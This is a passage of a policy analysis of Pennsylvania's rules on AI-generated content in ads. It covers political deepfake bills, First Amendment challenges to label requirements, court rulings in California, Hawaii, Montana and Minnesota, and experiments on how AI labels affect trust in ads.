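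Other critics thought the bill was too weak. Paul Takac, a Democrat on the House committee that handled it, voted for it but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the threat to elections is not limited to the 90 days before them and "doesn't end at midnight on election night". He also wanted the bill to cover people with no direct connection to a campaign. A private individual's fake video of election workers destroying ballots, posted the morning after the vote, would fall outside the bill because of both its timing and its maker.

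Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, doubts that AI-specific laws make much difference. He told Michigan Public (2026) that political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates.

Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, was more optimistic in 2025, telling the Inquirer that state laws had probably deterred campaigns and were part of the reason there had not yet been a flood of vicious deepfake ads. The 2026 campaign made this harder to believe. By July, about 30 states had laws on deceptive AI in campaign ads, but Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that most of the AI ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's count did not disclose their origins. The Associated Press report *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) also found that disclosure was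 often missing despite the state laws.

These reports do not show how often campaigns broke the law. Some of the ads ran in states without a label rule, and others may have used AI in ways that the rules don't cover. Without the laws, there might also have been even more unlabelled ads. But the numbers suggest that passing House Bill 811 would not by itself have ensured that voters saw labels, especially since a candidate would have had to go to court during a campaign to enforce it.

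### House Bill 811 in the Senate

The House passed the bill unanimously in late June 2025. It then went to the Senate Communications and Technology Committee, which later rewrote a separate bill that became Act 99. The political ad bill was still in committee in March 2026.

Its chair, Tracy Pennycuick, had supported similar legislation in 2024, when she told Government Technology that she wanted to reassure candidates that nobody would sway a vote with AI copies of them. She told Huangpu that she hoped her committee could address the issue, but did not commit to a vote on House Bill 811. Joe Pittman, the Senate majority leader, did not commit to a floor vote either. Neither gave a reason, so it is unclear whether they objected to the bill's content, preferred a Senate bill or had other priorities.

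House Bill 811 had still not become law on 27 October 2026, when Roach reported that some people hoped to change the rules. There is no sign that the Senate voted on it before the session ended five weeks later, so it has almost certainly lapsed. Its supporters would have to introduce a new bill in January and get it through the House again.

### The 2025 digital forgery law

Senate Bill 649, which Pennycuick sponsored and Shapiro signed in July 2025, made some deepfakes a form of criminal forgery. The Keystone reports that digital impersonation is a first-degree misdemeanour, or a third-degree felony if the person acts with fraudulent intent. In Pennsylvania, those grades carry maximum prison terms of five and seven years.

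The law was mainly a response to scams. *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, describes the felony as using AI-generated fakes to commit fraud or cause injury, such as by imitating a grandchild's voice to get money from an older person. Political fakes can be scams too. In April 2024, a robocall imitated state representative Clint Owlett's voice with AI and asked his constituents for their credit card details, supposedly for donations to the police. Anyone who did that today could face a felony charge, whether or not the politician was running for office.

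An attack ad is a more doubtful case because it aims to take votes from an opponent, not money from the audience. A prosecutor would probably have to argue that damage to the candidate's reputation is an injury. Pennycuick gave that argument some support when she wrote that deepfakes are often used to "injure personal reputations and disrupt the political process". But Pennsylvania courts read criminal laws strictly and may hesitate to treat lost votes as the kind of harm legislators had in mind.

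The law's protection for free speech is another obstacle. After the signing, Pennycuick said the law preserved parody, satire and other protected expression. A campaign would rely on that protection for almost any deepfake of an opponent. Its case would be strong if the ad was labelled or obviously a joke, but much weaker if the ad was a realistic, unlabelled video of the opponent confessing to a crime.

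Legislators do not seem to have thought the forgery law dealt with campaign ads. The House passed House Bill 811 days before Shapiro signed Senate Bill 649, and The Keystone reported that the Senate was still considering a separate measure on deepfakes in campaigns. Prosecutors also have reason to be cautious, because Pennsylvania elects its attorney general and district attorneys, and charging a candidate's staff shortly before an election would look partisan even if the evidence was good.

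### Federal rules on political deepfakes

The Federal Trade Commission's ban on deceptive advertising does not cover political ads, as WNEP explained during an earlier Pennsylvania campaign. Alison Dagnes, a political scientist at Shippensburg University, told the station that candidates "are allowed to lie in candidate ads". A candidate can still sue a rival for defamation over a damaging falsehood, but must prove that the rival knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is usually difficult, but it may be easier with a deepfake, because its makers know that the event never happened.

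Federal election law has a narrower rule. It forbids a candidate for federal office, or someone working for one, to fraudulently pretend to speak or act for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent. The Federal Election Commission considered new rules on deepfakes but concluded in 2024 that this ban already applies to AI. The ban most clearly covers something like a fake message that appears to come from the opponent's own campaign. It less clearly covers an ad in which a campaign openly attacks an opponent with a deepfake. It did not apply to Garrity, because governor is a state office.

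Two California Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, reintroduced the AI Ads Act in July 2026 to strengthen the federal ban. According to IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026), the bill would explicitly cover content made wholly or partly with AI and drop the requirement that the misrepresentation be damaging. A fake video of a senator endorsing a popular policy that she opposes could then be illegal. Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators in *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of AI* that an earlier federal bill would have required campaigns and outside groups to disclose their use of AI. That bill expired with the 2023–24 Congress.

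The federal rule most likely to affect a state campaign is about telephone calls. After the Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission restricted robocalls with AI-generated voices, as NewtownPANow (2024) reported. It ruled that an AI voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so callers generally need consent before using one in calls to mobile phones. The rule applies even if the message is true and the voice doesn't imitate a real person. If Garrity's campaign had put its fake Shapiro in an automated call instead of a video, it could have broken federal law.

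### Television stations and online platforms

Television and radio stations have little power to keep deepfakes out of candidates' ads. Under Section 315 of the federal Communications Act, a station that sells time to one candidate must offer the same opportunity to the others in the race, and it may not censor what they broadcast. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that a person attacked in a candidate's ad cannot sue the station for defamation, because the station cannot refuse the ad over its content.

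Candidates for federal office also have a right to buy a reasonable amount of airtime. Candidates for governor do not, so a Pennsylvania station could have refused to sell airtime to anyone in the race. But once a station had run Shapiro's ads, it could not reject Garrity's because of the deepfake or cut the deepfake out. These protections cover ads from a candidate's own campaign that include the candidate's voice or picture. Stations can reject an ad from a super PAC, and may be liable for defamation if they run it.

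State legislators have to work around this rule. Michigan requires disclaimers on AI political ads but exempts broadcasters that adopt a policy against running unlabelled ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *How battleground states are targeting AI and ‘deepfakes’ in political campaigns*. A station could have trouble applying such a policy to candidate ads that federal law forbids it to censor. House Bill 811 avoids the conflict by exempting broadcasters without that condition.

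The Federal Communications Commission proposed in July 2024 that stations announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content. The rule would have informed viewers but would not have let stations reject ads. Brendan Carr, who voted against the proposal, became the commission's chairman in January 2025, which made adoption much less likely.

Online platforms are private companies that Section 315 does not cover, so they can refuse political ads or set conditions for them. TikTok has banned paid political ads since 2019. In November 2023, Google began requiring election advertisers to clearly disclose synthetic content that realistically depicts people or events in a misleading way. It exempted minor edits such as cropping and colour correction. In 2024, Google began labelling some types of ads itself when the advertiser ticks a box.

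Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had a similar rule since January 2024. Political advertisers must disclose when realistic images, video or audio have been created or altered with AI or other digital tools to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The rule also covers realistic depictions of people who do not exist and footage of invented events. Meta adds a notice to ads with disclosed content and can reject ads whose sponsors fail to disclose it.

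Under these terms, a realistic deepfake of Shapiro would have needed a label if it ran as a paid ad on YouTube, which Google owns, or on Facebook, even though no state law required one. But both companies rely largely on advertisers to report their own use of AI, and they can change their rules at any time. A campaign that broke the rules could lose the ad or its advertising account but would not be fined. The campaign could also show the same video on television, where the station might have no right to refuse it.

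## Free speech limits on labels for commercial and political ads

The First Amendment limits what a state can require on any ad, but courts give states much more freedom to regulate commercial ads than political ones. Act 99 would probably survive a challenge, at least if judges apply it only to ads that mislead people about a product. A law like House Bill 811 would be harder to defend. Since August 2025, federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, and the Hawaii and Montana laws allowed deepfakes that carried a label.

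### Why courts treat the two kinds of ad differently

The US Supreme Court gave ordinary advertising almost no First Amendment protection until the 1970s. In 1976 it struck down a Virginia ban on advertising prescription drug prices, because shoppers have a strong interest in knowing the prices. But it left states free to act against misleading ads, because sellers can easily check the facts about their own products and because their profit motive makes regulation unlikely to deter them from advertising.

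These reasons don't apply well to political ads. Nobody can check whether a governor has "failed" the state the way a shop can check a coat's fabric. A volunteer group may drop an ad rather than risk a fine, and the officials who enforce the rules may want one side to win.

Even political lies have some protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. States can still punish lies that cause specific harms, as in fraud and defamation, but not lying in general.

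If a law restricts political speech because of its content, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would work. Few laws pass this test. Courts have often applied it to laws that force people to add a statement to non-commercial speech, but election spending is an important exception. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court used a milder test to uphold a rule that certain political ads must state who is responsible for them.

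### The two tests for commercial ads

In *Central Hudson* (1980), a New York electric company challenged a state ban on ads that encouraged people to use electricity. The Supreme Court set out a four-part test for restrictions on commercial speech:

1. The ad must concern something lawful and must not be misleading. Otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The state must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
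3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not go further than necessary.

The New York ban failed the fourth part because it also covered ads for energy-saving equipment.

*Zauderer* (1985) set an easier test for rules that require an advertiser to add information. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. A state can make advertisers include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts from customers.

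Act 99 requires a label without banning anything, so a court would probably start with the *Zauderer* test. If the label requirement failed, the court would apply *Central Hudson* or a stricter test, and the state would need evidence that unlabelled AI content harms shoppers and that the label reduces that harm.

Pennsylvania's constitution may protect advertisers more than the U.S. Constitution does. In *Insurance Adjustment Bureau v. Insurance Commissioner* (1988), the state Supreme Court struck down a 24-hour ban on soliciting business from fire victims because the state could have protected them in less intrusive ways. That law restricted speech rather than requiring a label, but a business challenging Act 99 in state court would probably cite the case.

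### Is the label factual and uncontroversial?

The required sentence, that the ad "contains content that was modified or generated using artificial intelligence", is easy to defend as factual. It is either true or false of a given ad, it doesn't praise or condemn AI, and the advertiser has to use it only if it is true.

An advertiser could argue that a true label can still mislead. If a hotel uses AI to add a swimming pool to a photograph that also shows its real rooms, guests may doubt the rooms too, because the label refers to the whole ad. But the label wording that Loeb & Loeb quotes would not prevent the hotel from adding that the rooms are real.

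The advertiser could also argue that using the label amounts to admitting that the ad is misleading, since on the narrow reading only misleading ads need one. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted a related argument in 2015 and struck down a rule that made companies state that their products had not been found "conflict free". The court thought the phrase implied moral blame for wars in central Africa. But the AI label is more neutral, and similar labels appear in New York on ads that mislead nobody about the product.

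The "uncontroversial" condition is slightly harder to meet. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post notices about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court's reasons were that the notice concerned services the centres didn't provide and that abortion was a controversial topic. People also disagree strongly about AI, but seldom about whether AI made a particular picture. A business might also object that the label describes how it made the ad, not what it sells. That objection is reasonable under the broad reading of the law but weaker under the narrow one, where the duty applies only if the AI content misleads people about the goods.

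The label therefore probably passes this part of the test.

### Is the duty tied to deception?

The Act's wording helps the state because an advertiser needs a label only if AI content creates a false consumer perception. The May 2026 amendment that narrowed the bill also supports the state's position. On the narrow reading, the state could ban every ad that needs a label, so it is hard to see why the First Amendment would prevent it from requiring a label instead.

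An AI label doesn't correct the deception. O'Neill makes this point about consumer protection, but it also matters constitutionally. In *Dwyer v. Cappell* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania heard the case of a New Jersey lawyer who had quoted judges' compliments on his website. New Jersey worried that readers would take the compliments for endorsements, so it required him to publish the full court opinions instead of excerpts. The court ruled for the lawyer, partly because reading a whole opinion would not clear up that misunderstanding. A hotel that advertised a pool it doesn't have could similarly argue that an AI label would not correct guests' belief that the pool exists.

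The state could answer that the label at least puts guests on their guard, and that the hotel's picture is false, while the lawyer's quotations were accurate. A judge is unlikely to have much sympathy for a business that misleads customers and then complains that the label failed to correct the ad.

On the broad reading, the label corrects the mistake of taking an AI picture for a photograph. But the picture is accurate, so the state has to explain why the mistake matters. In 1996, a federal appeals court in New York blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont relied on the public's wish to know, and the court held that consumer curiosity was not enough to justify the labels. Other courts have been more willing to uphold labels. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld country-of-origin labels on meat, even though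 the government did not defend them as a way to prevent deception.

*FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965) would be a useful precedent for the state. A television commercial seemed to show shaving cream softening sandpaper enough for a razor to shave it, but the "sandpaper" was sand on plexiglass. The Supreme Court held that hiding the substitution was deceptive even if the cream could do what the ad claimed, because viewers thought they were watching proof. The Court distinguished this from an ad that uses mashed potato in place of ice cream that would melt under studio lights, since that ad does not present the scoop as proof.

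An accurate AI picture of pierogies resembles the mashed potato. An AI-generated "before and after" picture for a skin cream is more like the sandpaper, even if the cream works. The broad reading would cover both, so it is much harder to defend constitutionally. Judges generally prefer to read a statute in a way that avoids constitutional doubt, which gives them another reason to choose the narrow reading.

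The label also must not be unduly burdensome. In 2019, the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20% of certain soft drink ads. Reading Act 99's sentence aloud would take about a third of a 15-second radio spot. A company that advertises in short audio clips might have a good complaint about its own ads, but that complaint wouldn't help a shop whose picture ads have room for a line of text.

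### Is the trigger too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they like. A challenger to Act 99 could cite the Senate objection that the bill never explained "false". The challenger could also point out that each district attorney can choose between the two readings. A cautious business might stop using lawful AI pictures because it cannot tell which ones need a label.

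The state replies that laws against deceptive advertising have used similarly general words for decades. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local ordinance on selling drug paraphernalia. It explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice before they act, especially if the penalties are civil. The Court added that requiring guilty knowledge can make a vague rule fairer. Stanciuc reports that the Act covers only knowing, reckless or wilful conduct, which would help the state if correct.

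The state probably has the better argument. A court can also remove much of the vagueness by choosing one of the two readings, without striking down any of the law. A business would have a stronger complaint if the state fined it for an accurate AI picture before any court had chosen, because it could not have known that the picture was "false".

### Rulings on election deepfake laws

Some states ban certain political deepfakes outright, while others allow them with a label. California passed a separate law setting requirements for online platforms. The table shows the latest known ruling on each of the main laws challenged in court.

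| Law | What it did | Latest ruling | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Banned many election deepfakes and required labels on others | Permanently blocked, August 2025 | Free speech and vagueness |
| California AB 2655 | Made large platforms remove deceptive election content | Permanently blocked, August 2025 | Federal immunity for platforms |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Banned deceptive election media without a disclaimer | Permanently blocked, January 2026 | Free speech and vagueness |
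| Minnesota's 2023 law | Bans deepfakes meant to influence elections | Still enforceable, February 2026 | Delay and lack of standing |
| Montana's deepfake law | Requires disclosure on campaign deepfakes | Blocked for the plaintiffs only, September 2026 | Free speech |

#### California

Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of a campaign ad. He challenged AB 2839, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

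Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden robocall as an example. But he found that the law favoured some viewpoints, because it penalised fakes that could harm a candidate but not flattering ones. He found it also favoured some speakers, because candidates could post labelled deepfakes of themselves and broadcasters could air labelled deepfakes, while most other people could not post harmful ones at all.

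California compared the law to older rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez rejected the comparison because the law covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and because anyone who received a deepfake could sue over it. He thought the state had narrower options, such as penalising false statements about when and where to vote, limiting lawsuits to candidates who had suffered actual harm, or paying for public education about AI. He said it could also rely more on existing defamation law and on fact-checking by users.

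Judge Mendez's reasoning on labels matters most for Pennsylvania. California's law allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer, but the required text was so large that it would fill the whole screen in many videos. The state asked him to apply the milder test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures, but he applied strict scrutiny and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke".

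Mendez ruled against AB 2655, California's platform law, because of Section 230, the federal immunity for platforms, not free speech. X Corp., which owns the social network X, had argued that the law conflicted with Section 230. Courthouse News reported that Mendez relied solely on this ground at a hearing on 5 August. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) later that month. The ruling protects platforms from such a law but does not protect a campaign that makes a deepfake.

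#### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 made it illegal to recklessly distribute "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted, unless it carried a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down on 30 January 2026, again in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, according to *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The Washington Times (2026) quotes her finding that the law discriminated by "content and speaker" and restricted protected political speech. Legal scholar Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

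The Montana case is closer to an ordinary campaign dispute. It was about a political mailer, according to O'Neil (2026) in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*. Montana had accused a political action committee of breaking the state's new deepfake law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The committee and former state legislator Dan Bartel sued, and in mid-September 2026 Judge Susan Watters stopped Montana from enforcing the law against them.

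Montana's law required labels, so the decision matters for bills that avoid an outright ban. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclaimers on negative political ads with AI content. If it left positive ads alone, it had the same viewpoint problem as California's law. Ibrahim's *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) reports that Watters found a likely First Amendment violation, which is a provisional judgment. The headline of Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026) overstates the ruling, since Montana can still enforce the law against anyone who did not sue. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA* generally prevents federal judges from blocking a law for people outside the lawsuit.

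#### Minnesota

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes remains in force, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls and state representative Mary Franson sued over the ban in September 2024. The district judge refused to block the law during the case, and a federal appeals court agreed on 9 February 2026. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Kohls lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the law threatened him personally (Moreno, 2026, *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*).

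The district judge had reasoned that the law does not cover clearly unbelievable content such as parody, according to States United's *Kohls v. Ellison*. States United, a legal group that helped Minnesota defend the law, has an interest in presenting the result as a success. But Kohls lost because the judge thought his videos were legal anyway. Mendez had decided that viewers could mistake similar videos for real ones. A law that covers only convincing fakes is easier to defend if judges don't count AI parody as convincing.

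X Corp. has also challenged Minnesota's law. The judge put its constitutional claims on hold during Kohls's appeal but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). On 2 December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X had no standing to bring that claim. The law covers people who intend to influence an election, and she found that X is "agnostic" about why users post deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. FindLaw reported that the wider legal dispute over the law was continuing, and no final ruling appears to have been issued since.

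### What the rulings would mean for House Bill 811

None of these decisions binds Pennsylvania courts, and no appeals court has ruled on whether an election deepfake law violates the First Amendment. But the three district judges who considered the question all sided with the speakers. *Almost Every First Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026), which the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the group representing Kohls, reposted from another site, calls the California rulings "a rout for the state". Its headline goes too far, since Minnesota's ban survives and courts have not ruled on most state laws on deceptive AI in campaign ads.

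House Bill 811 avoids some of the problems Mendez identified. It would apply to flattering deepfakes as well as hostile ones, so it doesn't favour a viewpoint in the same way. Only candidates could sue, and a campaign would have to act knowingly and intentionally to violate it. Because the bill exempts online services, a platform would have no reason to raise Section 230 against it.

The disclosure rule is the measure's main weakness, because the on-screen text and spoken readings it requires are at least as intrusive as the disclaimer that Mendez rejected. For a Spanish-language video, it also requires the disclosure in both Spanish and English. Supporters could cite *Citizens United*, but the rule in that case required ads to name their sponsor, and the spoken part was much shorter.

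AI parody would be another problem, because the bill exempts only human impressionists. The Babylon Bee is a company, so its AI parody of a governor could need the disclosure if a judge considered it a campaign advertisement. The court might also object to letting a judge take down an ad while a case is pending, because that would restrict the campaign's speech before anyone had proved a violation.

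A label rule for political ads could probably survive a court challenge in some form, but the version the House committee approved in June 2025 would be at serious risk of being struck down. Legislators could reduce that risk in a new version by requiring only one short on-screen sentence, exempting parody whether or not AI made it, and letting candidates sue only over fakes that cause them real harm. A separate rule against false information on voting dates and polling places would be even less likely to be struck down. But these changes would leave more deepfakes unlabelled.

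### Federal action against state AI laws

President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that opposes state regulation of AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered onerous, including any that violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information. A shop that advertises with AI pictures is arguably a deployer, so the order could in theory lead to a lawsuit over Act 99. The order also put some of states' federal broadband money at risk.

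An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that the Act is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal statute, and the free speech arguments would be the same ones a business could make. The order also says that state laws burden interstate commerce, but Act 99 treats businesses from Pennsylvania and elsewhere alike. Another part of the order is about states that make AI models change truthful outputs, but Act 99 regulates only what advertisers do with the outputs.

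Congress could override the Act but does not appear to have done so. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the governors of California and Pennsylvania were still signing AI advertising laws in autumn 2026. According to the Pennsylvania House, one of its committees approved a nonbinding resolution in April 2026 urging Congress and the White House to stop pursuing a moratorium.

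Act 99 would be more vulnerable to a future federal moratorium on state AI laws than Pennsylvania's older laws on deception. Proposals in 2025 made exceptions for laws that treat AI and other technologies alike. The Consumer Protection Law does that, but Act 99 applies only to AI. If Congress overrode Act 99, Pennsylvania could probably still sue a hotel for advertising a swimming pool it doesn't have, but could not require an AI label on the picture.

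### Who might challenge Act 99

No one appears to have sued over Act 99 yet or publicly threatened to. The state's largest business lobby supported the amendment that narrowed the law, and few companies would want to defend misleading ads in court.

The most plausible challenger is a business that uses accurate AI pictures of its products and doesn't want to label them. It could sue before being fined, but the Minnesota cases show that it would have to prove a real risk of enforcement. Governor Shapiro's statement, quoted by WHYY, that any ad using AI must disclose it would help prove that risk. The attorney general could weaken the lawsuit by announcing that accurate pictures need no label, although district attorneys might still disagree. If the case went ahead, a federal appeals court could ask the Pennsylvania Supreme Court what "false consumer perception" means before deciding whether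 the Act is constitutional.

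## What experiments show about AI labels on ads

A good AI label would make people more sceptical of misleading ads without reducing their trust in accurate ones or increasing their trust in unlabelled ones. Few experiments test all three effects. Most measure clicks or trust, and lower trust is an improvement only if the ad was misleading. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, labels that mention only the use of AI often lowered trust in accurate content too. Estimates of how much this harms advertisers vary widely.

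No published experiment appears to have used Act 99's own sentence, so anyone predicting its effect has to rely on tests of similar labels.

### Clicks on commercial ads

The abstract published in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) reports that disclosing the use of AI made ads up to 31.5% less effective. This is the figure that the advertising industry quotes most often. Anindya Ghose and Hyesoo Lee of New York University (NYU) conducted the study with two colleagues at Emory University.

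The team ran a laboratory experiment and then a field test with real banner ads for cosmetics and beauty brands. According to Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, Google showed ten kinds of ad a total of 105,999 times, some with labels such as "AI-generated" or "AI-designed". Dataïads sells software for making AI ads, so it had little reason to exaggerate how much labels hurt an ad's performance.

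| Ad | Views that led to a click |
|---|---|
| Made by human designers, no label | 3.73% |
| Made entirely by AI, no label | 4.44% |
| Made or modified by AI, with a label | 2.56% |

The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains that the 31.5% drop in clicks is the gap between labelled AI ads and unlabelled human-made ones. The summary in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* is easier to misread because it attributes the whole drop to telling consumers about AI. The labelled ads did about 42% worse than unlabelled ads made entirely by AI, but this comparison is rough because the labelled group seems to have included human designs that AI had only modified.

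Clicks also don't show whether the label helped anyone judge a shampoo. If the ad was accurate, the label drove customers away for no good reason. But in some versions AI had also redesigned the packaging, and Dataïads reports that these got about 15% more clicks than AI ads with the ordinary packaging. Shoppers who clicked on them may have expected a bottle that nobody sold. These ads would be the most likely in the study to need a label under Act 99, and a drop in clicks on them might be a good result.

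In an experiment by MediaScience, an advertising research company, none of the AI labels tested on a video ad significantly changed which brand people chose, how much they liked the ad or what they thought of the brand. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that the company tested the ad on 900 Americans. Some saw a text label for the first three seconds, from the fourth to the sixth second, or throughout the ad. Others saw an icon throughout, and a control group saw no label.

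MediaScience developed an AI video platform that was part of the study, so it had a commercial interest in finding that labels do no harm. The sample was also fairly small, with about 180 people in each of five groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss.

Even so, the two results are compatible. People decide almost instantly whether to click on a banner, and the words "AI-generated" may put them off. MediaScience's participants watched a whole ad for a study and then answered questions about it, so the label was less likely to make them turn away. For a Pennsylvania shop, the label is therefore likely to matter more on a banner than in a video, although neither study measured sales.

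A much larger study suggests that people react to the belief that AI made an ad, even without a label. *AI Disguise* analysed more than 16 billion ad views and found that AI-generated images won more clicks than human-made ones, but only if they did not look like AI. According to a summary from the Technical University of Munich, people thought about 59% of the AI ads might be human-made. A label would remove that advantage. However, the researchers compared ads that businesses had chosen to run, so other differences between the ads may explain part of the result.

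Recognising that an ad was written by AI doesn't always put people off. In one experiment in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants preferred AI-written ads to human-written ones by 59.1% to 40.9%, and those who correctly identified the AI ads still preferred them overall. But they had guessed without being told, and a formal disclosure may feel more like a warning.

### Political ads and policy messages

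The political experiment with the label closest to Act 99's comes from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. It produced two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate with the same script, one made without AI and one that used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Only some participants saw the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," but all recorded their reactions moment to moment.

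According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval fell sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared. Viewers paid more attention to the ad but also became more suspicious of it. This happened even with the version made without AI, so they were reacting to the label, not to anything odd in the footage.

The article gives neither the sample size nor the size of the fall. The consultants' association has an interest in the result, because its members make political ads and would have less work to do under looser rules. The finding about the version without AI is still plausible, since it fits earlier academic work.

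That earlier work includes a 2024 study by NYU's Center on Technology Policy, in which more than 1,000 people watched ads for fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. Viewers found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing if their ads carried a disclaimer, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Scott Babwah Brennen, who led the study, told Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that labels "hurt candidates that use generative AI". A label on an attack ad would therefore hurt the attacker. A campaign that ran a labelled deepfake under a law like House Bill 811 might lose votes, which would discourage deepfakes even if no court imposed a penalty.

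Labels seem to have less effect on whether people accept a political argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the AI label did not make the messages significantly less persuasive.

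A British experiment similarly found that AI labels reduced trust but not persuasion. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of about 3,900 people and a news article about a proposed policy. Readers thought the article was less accurate when it carried an AI label, but their support for the policy did not change.

These two results probably don't apply to deepfakes. An argument for paying student athletes can be convincing no matter who wrote it, but a fake video of a governor taking a bribe persuades people only if they think the bribe happened. Learning that AI made the video should therefore matter much more. The results are more relevant to an ad in which an AI narrator lists a candidate's positions.

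### People often miss the label

In the consultants' experiment, many people missed the disclaimer when it was in small type, and larger type measurably reduced viewers' trust. A campaign that has to use a label therefore has a reason to make it as small as the law allows.

MediaScience's results were similar. More participants (42%) preferred the icon than any other label, but it did the least to make viewers aware that AI had made the ad. A text label in the first three seconds raised awareness by 28%, and one shown throughout the ad raised it by 36%.

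Act 99 requires a readable label but apparently sets no minimum type size, so a shop could use type so small that few customers notice it and argue that it is large enough to read.

### Labels reduce trust in accurate content

People often think less of something when they learn that AI made it, even if nothing is wrong with it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which attributes those experiments to Schilke and Reimann, adds that this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A shop therefore can't expect customers to be more forgiving because the law required the label.

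Some of this distrust is reasonable. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes another experiment, in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they thought AI had made them. Someone buying a watercolour may care whether an artist painted it, so a print shop that labels its AI pictures can lose that customer without misleading anyone. It is less clear what a customer gains from distrusting an accurate picture of a hotel room.

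*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested AI labels on social media images in a survey experiment with more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. The researchers paired AI-generated and human-made images with true and false claims, so they could separate the effect of the label from the truth of the post. Earlier studies had often used only misleading AI images, so any loss of belief looked like a success. In this experiment, participants were less likely to believe true claims when the accompanying image had an AI label.

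The explanation given with a label can make people react less negatively. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used them to save money. They still trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs. Act 99 leaves businesses free to add such an explanation, for example that AI generated the background but the coat is real.

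### Unlabelled content can seem more trustworthy

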